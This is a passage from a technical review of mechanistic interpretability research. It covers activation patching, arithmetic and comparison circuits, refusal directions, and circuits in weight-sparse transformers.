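In successes, patching the residual state removed the prohibition's effect and raised the probability of the forbidden word. The mean rise was below 0.01 for states up to layer 17, at most 0.07 up to layer 25, 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer, so its state at this position fully determines the prediction. The 0.38 is therefore the whole difference between the two runs, regardless of which layers produced it.

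Patching the state after layer 25 recovers less than a fifth of the difference (0.07/0.38). Layers 26 and 27 can still read the prohibition from earlier positions, and they restore most of its effect.

Patching the attention delta of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10. Attention is still needed, because the prohibition appears earlier in the prompt and only attention can bring it to the answer position. Several layers may each fetch part of it, so that replacing one leaves the others in place. Patching a group of attention layers and then restoring the later MLPs, as in the refusal experiment, would test this.

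Rana estimated how much each MLP delta contributes to the forbidden word's logit, without patching the deltas. For prompts where the word was a very likely answer, the last MLP added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. The last attention layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The larger difference is in the MLP, but these figures don't show whether the MLP caused the failures or passed on a difference already in its input.

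In failures, patching the residual state lowered the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.15, so on average the prohibition had made the word more likely. This is partly because a failure is defined as a case where the model still prefers the word despite the prohibition. Even so, naming a word can make it more likely, as the prohibition raised the word's probability in 27 percent of all failures and 13 percent of successes.

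### Short-term or long-term

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports an experiment in which the best single site to patch was an attention layer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 classified goals as short-term or long-term. Each of the 160 prompt pairs matched a short-term goal, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family, with a long-term one, such as becoming a top chef in the city. Each patch replaced one delta at the last position. The best attention delta, in layer 24, recovered 31% of the logit difference between the runs, and the best MLP delta, in layer 27, recovered 13%.

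The effect of a patch to layer 24 includes the response of later MLPs, so the comparison doesn't show that attention alone determines the decision. The small effects of single MLPs could also mean that several of them contribute jointly. Nobody has restored the later MLP deltas in this task, so it is unknown how much of the patch's effect passes through them.

When the researchers patched the delta of the MLP in layer 35, the last layer, from a short-term prompt into a long-term one, the log-probability of "short" fell by 0.264 on the same scale, which looks odd at first. When they patched in the opposite direction, it rose by 0.167.

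A layer that consistently lowers the model's answer would behave this way. If its delta lowers "short" for short-term goals, patching that delta into a long-term run lowers "short" there too, and replacing it with a long-term delta in the short-term run makes "short" more likely. The logit differences support this reading. Patching layer 35 at all positions moved them slightly in the wrong direction for both kinds of pair, by 0.085 and 0.064. These results don't rule out that the effect comes from the final normalisation.

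The layer 33 MLP is harder to explain. Its delta from a short-term prompt raised "short" by 0.311, but its delta from a long-term prompt had no comparable effect. With patches at all positions, it moved the logit difference by 0.134 when the source was a short-term prompt and by only 0.012 when the source was long-term. A researcher who tested only one direction would have ranked this MLP among the most or the least important, depending on which direction they chose.

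The layers that matter also depend on the task. When the same model chose between investments, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, attention in layer 24 again had the largest effect, but the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 ranked third and fourth. In the classification task, patching all positions instead of only the last one revealed effects from the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and 18.

### A switch, or a direction?

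None of these experiments shows that the model stores the decision as a discrete variable. Refusing or answering is close to a yes-or-no outcome, but refusal evidence is a continuous score, and its intermediate values may be just as meaningful in the model's computation. The effect of a prohibition is clearly graded. Among the failures Rana examined, the forbidden word became more likely in 27 percent, hardly changed in 33 percent and became noticeably less likely in 40 percent, though not enough to prevent the failure.

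The patches also do not show that a decision lies in one direction, because each replaced a whole delta or a whole state. Zong and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether one direction in the residual stream controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction largely controls refusal in each model they studied, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that several such directions together span a cone.

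*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal. Their cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. If the directions shared one component and were otherwise unrelated, a similarity of 0.5 would mean that the shared component makes up half of each direction's squared length. Steering along the different directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction may therefore be enough to change how often a model refuses without capturing everything its refusals represent.

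The investment task comes closest to a discrete variable. In the residual state after layer 31, the time horizons given in the prompts form a curved sequence from seconds to centuries. Over the few tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's, this sequence changes into two groups, one for each preference. The groups overlap heavily at the first of these tokens and are clearly separate at the last. This result comes from projecting the states onto a few directions, so it shows how they are arranged but not that later layers use only the group.

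Adding a fitted direction to the residual stream shifted the model's preferences. At layer 22, the score for choosing the long-term option rose from 0.17 without steering to 0.68, 0.93 and 1.39 as the added vector grew. The increase was gradual, but the score is an average over 20 prompts, so it would also rise gradually if the model's choice on each prompt switched abruptly at a different strength.

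## Arithmetic and number comparison: operands moved by attention, results computed by MLPs

Numbers are easier to control in a prompt than harmfulness, which is hard to add without changing much else. A researcher can change one operand, or change both while keeping the answer the same, to test whether a delta carries the inputs of a calculation or its result.

### The greater-than circuit

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Their score, the total probability of the later years minus that of all other years, averaged 81.7 percent over 10,000 sentences.

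For the source run, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which moves probability to wrong answers. They used path patching to test one route at a time, starting with each component's direct route to the output, and then worked backwards through the components that mattered.

This search found four MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9, all acting at the last token. When only this circuit received the original sentence and everything else received the 01 version, the score was 72.7 percent. Swapping the two inputs gave −36.6 percent. The negative score makes sense because GPT-2 mostly favours the first 15 to 20 years after the start year, and for 1701 these usually come before the real start year.

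Hanna and colleagues also measured how much performance fell when they patched each MLP's direct route to the output or its routes through later MLPs:

| MLP | Drop from the direct route | Drop from routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

The layer-11 MLP is the last one, so it can only act directly.

Changing the start year to 01 also changes which answers are valid, so path patching alone can't distinguish a head that delivers "32" from an MLP that raises the logits of years above 32. Hanna and colleagues therefore multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix to get its contribution to each year's logit. The heads raised the logit of the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 raised the logits of the years after it, and MLP 11 did so for roughly the next 50 years. This projection isn't an intervention, but it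 identifies the same important components as patching.

No single neuron could make the comparison, because each one writes a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on the input, while the set of valid years changes with the start year. The summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 produced a rough greater-than pattern.

It is less clear how the heads encode the start year. The states entering the MLPs are ordered by year, but removing all linearly extractable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7 percent. GPT-2 also uses the same components on prompts where they lead to the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still favours later years, although the war must have started earlier.

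### Keeping the answer fixed

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used a more direct way to separate operands from results. They patched single attention and MLP deltas between questions such as "How much is 14 plus 18?" that differ only in their numbers. They scored each patch by the relative change in the probabilities of the two answers:

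effect = ½ [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here r is the source answer, r′ is the base answer, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch.

In GPT-J, the patches had large effects at the first MLP on the operand tokens, and at the last token in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a delta that carries the answer should do little here, because that delta is nearly the same in both runs, but patching one that carries operands should still have an effect. If a patch brought only the 25 into the second question, the sum would become 25 + 18 = 43. The XOR pair in which both runs output 1 works the same way.

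With r = r′, the formula reduces to ½(x + 1/x) − 1, where x is P\*(r)/P(r). Its value increases when the probability of the right answer changes in either direction, so halving that probability and doubling it both score 0.25. To compare the two settings, Stolfo and colleagues took log(1 + effect) for every MLP at every position and calculated the share that came from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token.

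| Answers in the two runs | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| The same | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The attention effects hardly changed, and layer 13 had the largest in both settings. Among the last-token MLPs, layers 19 and 20 had the largest effects when the answers differed, and layers 14 to 18 did when the answers matched. The later MLPs therefore carry something close to the result, while the earlier ones may still be processing operands.

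The late MLPs mattered less when GPT-J only had to copy a number from the prompt (8.7 percent) or recall a fact (4.2 percent). Fine-tuning can strengthen their role. In Pythia 2.8B, their share on questions with three operands rose from 13.5 to 24.7 percent after fine-tuning, which brought the model's accuracy on those questions to about 40 percent.

Stolfo and colleagues also patched single entries of the layer-19 MLP output. They called these entries neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual-stream delta. Of the 400 coordinates with the largest effects on arithmetic in digits, half were also among the top 400 for arithmetic in number words. The overlap with the top 400 for factual questions was about 10 percent, no more than chance. The 400 coordinates make up a tenth of the vector, so the result doesn't suggest that any one coordinate holds the answer.

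*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on an addition task and swapped one delta at a time at the position of an output digit. In most cases, attention patches changed the predicted digit more often than MLP patches did. The main exception was the hundreds digit, where MLP patches had the larger effect in three of the four model variants. But this measure counts every changed prediction, so it can't show whether attention brought in new operands or an already computed digit.

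### Weekdays, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The input is August, the offset is six and the output is February. They also asked about weekdays, 24-hour times and ordinary sums.

They began by patching whole residual states. Suppose the base prompt asks for the day five days after Thursday, and the source prompt asks for the day two days after Tuesday. The patched answer shows which variable moved:

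- Saturday means that only the offset moved (two days after Thursday).
- Sunday means that only the input moved (five days after Tuesday).
- Thursday means that the patch transferred the source's answer, or both of its operands.

At the last token, patching the state at layer 15 transferred the offset in 81 percent of the weekday pairs. Patching the same token from about layer 18 onward transferred the output. Patching cleanly transferred the input alone only at the weekday's own token, and only up to about layer 17.

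Attention brings the offset to the last token at layer 15 and the input later, probably in layer 18, so patching the whole state after the input arrives always moves both. Patching the layer-18 attention delta could avoid this if that layer brings the input and little else.

Feucht and colleagues instead used distributed alignment search, which fits a small set of directions so that swapping the values along them changes one chosen variable. They fitted up to 16 directions for each variable at the last token and tested them on new pairs. They patched the operands just before the layer-18 MLP and the output just after it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model answered as predicted.

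| Task | Input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Output, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swapping the input month just after the MLP worked about 80 percentage points less often than swapping it just before. The residual stream at these two points differs only by the MLP delta. The month may still be in the stream after the MLP, but the MLP has already used it, so swapping it there is too late to change what the MLP writes. In ordinary addition, the two operands were harder to separate, though the sum was as easy to swap as in the other tasks.

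MLPs can finish such a calculation without further input from attention. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) set all attention deltas to zero from a chosen layer onward while the model solved three-digit additions. Accuracy collapsed when the removal began at layer 16 or earlier but hardly changed when it began at layer 17 or later, so by layer 17 the last token must already have everything needed for the sum.

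### A sum in base ten

Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama answers a question about months that requires adding 6 and 8, it first computes 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this rather than moving around a circle of months, even though its representations at the month tokens form one.

They tested this by swapping the fitted output directions between tasks. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into any month question should give February, and at layer 18 such patches worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without a patch. Patching from a month question into an addition prompt made the model output the sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never made it answer with a month.

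The patches also explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama answers every month question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but 55 percent of them when it is higher. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching into an addition prompt gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. The model had often done the addition correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

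The model represents the sum as positions on several circles. A circle with period T places the number n at an angle of 360n/T degrees. For 14, this gives 144 degrees on the circle with period 10, 288 degrees with period 5 and 0 degrees with period 2. The period-10 circle identifies the last digit, and the period-2 circle separates odd from even. Llama uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in all the tasks, though the longest matter less when the sums are small.

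In the layer-18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer, do most of the computation. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual state. In the hours task, 17 of them take one reading mostly from the input and the other mostly from the offset, so the product depends on both. Neurons with the same period write into the same plane, and their contributions add up to a vector pointing at the sum. Setting all 28 to zero lowered addition accuracy from 95 to 24 percent. Keeping only these 28 in that layer left accuracy at 86 percent.

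Steering along the circles also moved the answers in the predicted direction on average, but the researchers had to enlarge the signal tenfold, and the result varied between prompts. The account fits weekdays less well. The model seems to number them with a shift of four, and Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand why. They studied only one model and did not explain how it converts the sum into a month or a day.

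### Comparing two numbers

Newer methods give a less tidy picture than the original circuit did of how GPT-2 makes greater-than comparisons. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. They selected features using one sentence about a war that began in 1711, then examined those features for other start years.

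Some of the strongest features raised large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Another feature was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and raised numbers between about 10 and 30, and another was active only for 11. Some features had no obvious role in the comparison. One raised even numbers after odd start years and was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

These narrow features look more like a lookup table than the broad neurons in the original study do. But selecting features from one sentence favours those specific to its start year. The researchers suggest that averaging over many sentences might give a cleaner circuit. They also measured the features' contributions to the logits without patching them, so the results don't show which features the model needs.

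Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, patched both attention and MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a similar task. In one example, the base prompt ends in "The maximum of 12 and 61 is", and the source prompt has 99 in place of 12. After a successful patch, the model answers 12, not 99. The patch therefore transfers which position holds the larger number, and the model then reads the number at that position from the base prompt.

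Head 14 in layer 14 brings the first number to the position of the second. Its output is added to the residual stream, which already holds the second number along another direction. The MLPs in layers 14 and 15 then compare the two. The table shows how often the model chose the expected number after a patch, judged by the number's first digit.

| Patched value | First number differs | Second number differs |
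|---|---|---|
| First number, at its own position | 94.0% | – |
| First number, in the head's output | 46.0% | 0% |
| Second number, before layer 14 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Both numbers, in the head's output and before layer 14 | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| Both numbers, just before the layer-14 MLP | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Result, after the layer-15 MLP | 100% | 65.5% |

Every patch in the table changes one direction, or two for the rows with both numbers. When Hindupur and colleagues searched for the important heads, patching a head's whole output alone had almost no effect, so they also restored the layer-13 state at the same position, either fully or along the second number's direction. The 46 percent in the table comes from a fitted direction, and about a fifth of that direction's length lies outside what the head can write. The figure may therefore overstate what the head does on its own.

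The second and fourth rows suggest why a single head can look unimportant. When the first number differs, patching the second number's direction alone has no effect, but adding it to the head patch raises the success rate from 46 to 67.5 percent. The effect of one vector depends on the other, as with attention and MLP deltas in refusal. The greater-than experiment in GPT-2 could detect such heads because it tested necessity, corrupting one route at a time in a run that otherwise worked.

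Patching a whole state can also look more successful than it is. When the second number differed, replacing the full layer-13 state at its position gave the expected first digit in 98 percent of cases but the correct full number in only 11.5 percent. In one case, with a source number of 70 and a base number of 33, the model answered 30. The state had transferred the result of the comparison along with a digit. Patching only the second number's direction gave the correct full number in 78.5 percent of cases.

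Twelve MLP neurons, six in each of layers 14 and 15, compute much of the comparison. Those in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and some in layer 15 combine these responses into a comparison over the full range. When Hindupur and colleagues patched both numbers but held these neurons at their base values, the patch was much less effective. They tested mainly whether sites are sufficient and don't claim that the model has no other way to compute the answer.

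When comparing three numbers, the model records at the second and third whether each is the largest so far. A head in layer 20 then copies this information to the last token. Attention moves results as well as operands in this task, so an effect from patching a late attention head is not evidence that the head moves raw numbers.

### Which variables are discrete, and the case of the carry

The comparison result in Qwen is the clearest discrete variable in these studies. After the layer-15 MLP, it has roughly one value along a single direction when the first number is larger and another when the second is larger. The operands' values along their fitted directions instead grow roughly with the logarithm of the number. In Llama, a sum has many possible values and is represented on several circles. GPT-2's greater-than result is a preference over a range of years.

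A carry should be an ideal discrete variable, because it is always 0 or 1 when two numbers are added. But evidence for a carry is easy to confuse with evidence for a digit of the answer. Mueller and colleagues found what looked like a carry at the last token in the middle layers. They concluded that the site probably held the tens digit of the answer, which always changed together with the carry in their prompt pairs.

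Suppose the base prompt is 17 + 25 = 42, and we want to know whether a patch transfers the carry or the tens digit of the answer. If the source is 13 + 24 = 37, which has no carry, the patched answer is 32 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them. If the source is 30 + 47 = 77, which also has no carry, we can, because transferring the carry gives 32 and transferring the tens digit gives 72.

Other studies have used probes to look for carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained separate probes for the carry into a column, the carry out of it and the resulting digit. It balanced examples with and without a carry so that a probe couldn't succeed just by guessing the more common value, though decoding a value still doesn't show that the model uses it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the digit sum and the incoming carry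 as two streams that the model resolves at the same time. Some of its problems add three numbers, so the carry can also be 2.

A small transformer trained only on multiplication shows stronger signs of a separate carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), the answers have a space before each digit, and the model represents the incoming carry at that space, where it predicts the next digit. The carry takes several values, such as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6. The evidence is the arrangement of the states, which doesn't by itself show that later layers use the carry. The paper suggests that large pretrained models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required them to learn one.

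## Weight-sparse transformers: quote type and nesting depth in single coordinates

In the ordinary models described so far, isolating a variable usually took one or more fitted directions, because ordinary training rarely aligns a variable with a single residual coordinate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with most of its weights forced to zero. They then found variables, such as whether a string opened with a single or a double quote, in single coordinates of single deltas.

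### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept from all the weights to its final value, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update to it is large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

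They also limited the activations, though less severely, keeping only the quarter of values with the largest magnitude at each layer's input and output and inside the MLPs and attention heads. Most of the experiments used models with 2,048 residual coordinates, so a delta can change at most 512 of them at any position. The residual state has no such limit because it is the sum of many deltas.

Sparse weights remove most of the freedom to rotate the residual stream. Suppose a neuron reads only coordinate 1, with a weight of 2. Rotating coordinates 1 and 2 by 45 degrees produces an equivalent network in which the neuron reads both, each with a weight of about 1.41. A tight limit on nonzero weights favours the original, which needs one weight instead of two. For a similar reason, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-2's normalisation with one that only rescales the vector. GPT-2's version also subtracts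 the average of the entries, which moves zeros away from zero.

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser worsens its predictions but makes its circuits smaller. Making the model wider improves this trade-off.

### Nodes, edges and pruning

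A circuit here is a set of nodes connected by edges. An edge is a single nonzero weight, and a node is one of four things:

- a residual read, which is one coordinate of the residual state as a layer receives it, after normalisation;
- a neuron activation;
- an attention channel, which is one entry of a head's query, key or value vector;
- a residual write, which is one coordinate of the delta from one attention or MLP layer.

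A residual write is a single coordinate of a residual-stream delta. The paper's label `10.attn.resid_delta.83` refers to coordinate 83 of the attention delta in layer 10, counting layers from zero. If two layers write to coordinate 83, each has its own write node, but both add to the same coordinate of the residual state.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. They then looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform each task. Every node gets a switch, which applies to all prompts and all token positions. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the pretraining text, an operation called mean ablation. A training procedure sets the switches to minimise

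task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ controls how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. A switch is either on or off and so has no useful gradient, which the procedure handles by substituting a smooth function when it computes gradients. Afterwards, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the final logits of the pruned model, and say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

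Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the nodes in the circuit. This severely damaged task performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient under mean ablation.

### Closing a string

In one task, a Python string opens with a single or a double quote, and the model must close it with the same kind. The tokenizer joins the opening quote to the bracket before it, so the opening token is either `("` or `('`. The circuit has four steps:

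1. The embedding of the opening token marks a single quote in one residual coordinate and a double quote in another.
2. At the same token, two neurons in the layer-0 MLP read these coordinates. Neuron 985 is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects quotes. Neuron 460 is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it gives the quote type. Each neuron writes to its own coordinate.
3. At the last token, head 82 in layer 10 searches for the quote. Its key reads the detector coordinate, and its value reads the type coordinate.
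4. The head writes the quote type to the residual stream at the last token, which favours the matching closing quote.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) counts five residual coordinates in this circuit. Two hold the embedding's marks, two hold the neurons' outputs, and the fifth receives the head's output. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges in total. The edges add up to nine if each neuron reads both embedding coordinates (four edges) and writes to one coordinate (two), the key and the value each read one (two), and the head writes to one (one).

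The head combines its inputs as any attention head does. With query q at the last token, and keys kᵢ and values vᵢ at earlier tokens:

αᵢ = exp(q kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q kⱼ)

output = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens, q kᵢ is 6 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else, and the value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. The attention weight on the quote is then 403/(403 + 19), or about 0.96, and the head outputs +0.96 or −0.96. The query only needs to be positive, and in the circuit it is the same for every prompt. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant over all pretraining text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

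Coordinate 83 of this layer's attention delta also encodes quote type outside the task. Across the pretraining text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it is unusually clear, and say many nodes are less specific.

### Which patches should work

We can predict the results of patching from the circuit. Suppose the base prompt opens a string with `("`, and the source prompt is identical except that it opens with `('`. The table shows whether each patch should switch the closing quote from double to single. These predictions are inferences from the circuit; Gao and colleagues used activation patching to check their descriptions of nodes, but they did not report this set of patches.

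| Patched site | At the opening quote | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP delta, layer 0 | Yes | No |
| Type coordinate of that delta | Yes | No |
| Detector coordinate of that delta | No | No |
| Whole residual state before layer 10 | Yes | No |
| Whole attention delta, layer 10 | No | Yes |
| Coordinate 83 of that delta | No | Yes |

The MLP delta should work at the opening quote because it contains the quote type and is added before any later layer in the circuit reads the type. At the last token, the layer-0 MLP receives the same input in both runs, so its delta is the same too. The attention delta should work at the last token because it brings the quote type there. At the opening quote it comes too late, since head 82 reads that token's state before the layer-10 delta is added. In factual recall, too, MLP deltas mattered at the subject and attention deltas at the end of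 the prompt.

Patching the detector coordinate alone should do nothing if both prompts have a quote at that position, because its value is similar for both kinds of quote. If the source prompt had no quote there, the same patch would hide the quote from head 82, although the other coordinate would still contain the quote type.

The pruned model contains only this route, so patching the type coordinate alone should have nearly the same effect as patching the whole MLP delta. In the full model, the coordinate patch could recover less of that effect, because other heads or neurons might also carry the quote type. Running these patches in the full model would therefore test the circuit independently of the pruning.

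### Counting nesting depth

Another task asks whether to close a Python list with `]` or `]]`, which depends on whether it is a flat or a nested list. Here the variable passes through attention from the start. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three coordinates, 759, 826 and 1711. In layer 2, a value channel of head 125 adds these up, which makes it a detector of opening brackets. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight and simply averages the detector over the text so far:

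depth signal = (1/n) Σᵢ bᵢ

In this simplified form, bᵢ is 1 if token i is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of tokens. The head writes the result to coordinate 1249, where a larger value means deeper nesting.

The model then has to turn this graded signal into a choice between two tokens. Head 80 in layer 4 does so by using coordinate 1249 as its query. The head has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs attention when no token matches the query strongly. If we treat the rest of the text as a single token with key k and write the sink as exp(s), the attention to the text is:

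exp(q k) / (exp(q k) + exp(s))

With s = 5, this is about 0.05 when q k is 2 and 0.95 when q k is 8, so a moderate difference in depth becomes nearly an on-off signal. The head writes this signal to coordinate 1079, which is positive only in nested lists and makes `]]` more likely.

Gao and colleagues describe three meaningful values for the depth signal in coordinate 1249 (outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one), but only two for head 80's output in coordinate 1079. They also tested whether they could replace every node in a circuit with a step function that takes only two values. This often worked, but the results were noisy. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller, but it generally made two-valued nodes harder to obtain.

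The account also simplifies the network, because layer 3 writes to coordinate 1249 as well. One of its heads copies the layer-2 signal, and head 85 repeats the bracket count. Gao and colleagues found that setting layer 3's write to zero raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's write raised the loss by 0.0007. They concluded that layer 3 mostly amplifies the same signal, so they removed it from the circuit and enlarged layer 2's write to compensate. They warn that rescaling nodes this way can hide real complexity if used freely.

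Suppose we patch coordinate 1249 of the layer-2 attention delta, at the last token, from a nested list into a flat one. The layer-3 head that copies the signal should copy the patched value, but head 85 will still count the flat list's brackets, so the total in coordinate 1249 should end up between the flat and nested values. Because head 80 applies a threshold, the answer might switch almost completely or hardly at all. Patching coordinate 1249 of the whole residual state after layer 3 should avoid this problem. Patching MLP deltas should do little to locate the depth itself, since attention does the counting and thresholding, although the last MLP also reads coordinate 1079 before the output.

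### Fooling the bracket counter

Because the circuit averages over the text, it should make predictable mistakes. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` |
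| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 14 | 0.21 | `]]` |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of mistake. Unmatched opening brackets in a code comment led the model to close a flat list with `]]`. Making a nested list very long led it to predict `]`, an error that tracked the value of coordinate 1249. They call this effect context dilution. It also occurred in the full model, so pruning didn't cause it.

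The dilution attack also worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability. This suggests that they too estimate depth from something that fades as the text grows longer. They may not average a bracket detector or keep the depth in one coordinate, though, since other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

### Tracking the type of a variable

Some Python variables are sets, which take `.add`, and others are strings, to which a program can append text with `+=`. In this task, the code first defines a variable called `current` as either `set()` or an empty string, and the model must later choose the right continuation. Gao and colleagues believe that the model uses two attention steps:

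1. Head 73 in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token that gives its initial value, such as `set()`.
2. When the name appears again later, head 26 in layer 6 uses it to find the token that now carries the same name, and copies the type from there to the last token.

This circuit uses seven attention channels, which 100 edges connect to the rest of the network. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quote circuit have 41 such edges, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283, and the components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. They think it might be possible to discover the quote circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that this would be hard for the other two circuits.

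Variable tracking also shows that ordinary patching can miss a write the answer depends on. If the base prompt defines `current` as a set and the source prompt defines it as a string, head 73 copies the same name in both runs, so patching what it writes should have little effect. In the word-assembly experiments, the attention delta looked inactive for the same reason whenever the two words shared their first piece.

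Mean ablation can find head 73 because it removes the name instead of swapping it for an identical one. Gao and colleagues found that pruning with patched activations made good scores easier to get but produced less satisfactory circuits, which is one reason they preferred mean ablation. However, the frozen average may not resemble any value the model normally produces.

### Carrying an edit into a dense model

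Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to imitate a dense one. They placed a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's residual state to the sparse model's and a linear decoder that maps it back. One part of the training loss measured the bridges' translation error. Another measured how far the predictions of hybrid models, which start as one network and switch to the other at a bridge, differed from the dense model's.

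A change to one coordinate of the sparse model then becomes a change along a direction in the dense model. At token t, the edit is:

h_dense(t) ← h_dense(t) + s [c_source(t) − c_base(t)] g

Here c is the value of the chosen coordinate in the sparse model, g is the corresponding decoder row, rescaled to fit the dense model, and s sets the strength from 0 (no edit) to 1 (full patch). This coordinate is part of the residual state at a layer's input, so the experiments test what layers read from the residual stream rather than the deltas they write to it.

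In the quote task, both models had four layers. Gao and colleagues chose a coordinate that held the quote type at the input to the last attention layer, and changed it from its double-quote value to its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

The other experiment used lines of code ending in `True`, where `while True` needs a colon and `return True` needs a new line. A coordinate at the input to the last MLP was strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. Moving it to its value on `while True` made the dense model more likely to produce a colon after `return True`, but the effect was smaller than for quotes.

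Both edits show that a single coordinate in the sparse model can identify a direction that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the variable in the same way. Training adjusted the sparse model and the bridges until the dense model's later layers worked with translated states, and a direction can change an answer through a route that the dense model doesn't normally use. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

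Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, obtain sparse units without training a second network. They approximate one weight matrix W of an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. In GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders and another trained replacement with less than 1 percent of their data. At equal accuracy, its circuits generally had fewer connections. Most of these comparisons replaced a single MLP matrix. In GPT-2 small, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, but needed additional training to correct the accumulated errors. Sparse connections make it easier to trace which coordinates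 a unit uses, but they don't imply that any one of them carries a variable in the dense model.

### Does pruning find the model's own mechanism?

A pruned circuit can perform a task in a way that the full model doesn't. Drori (2026) tested this in a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result largely held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. But the circuits failed several checks.

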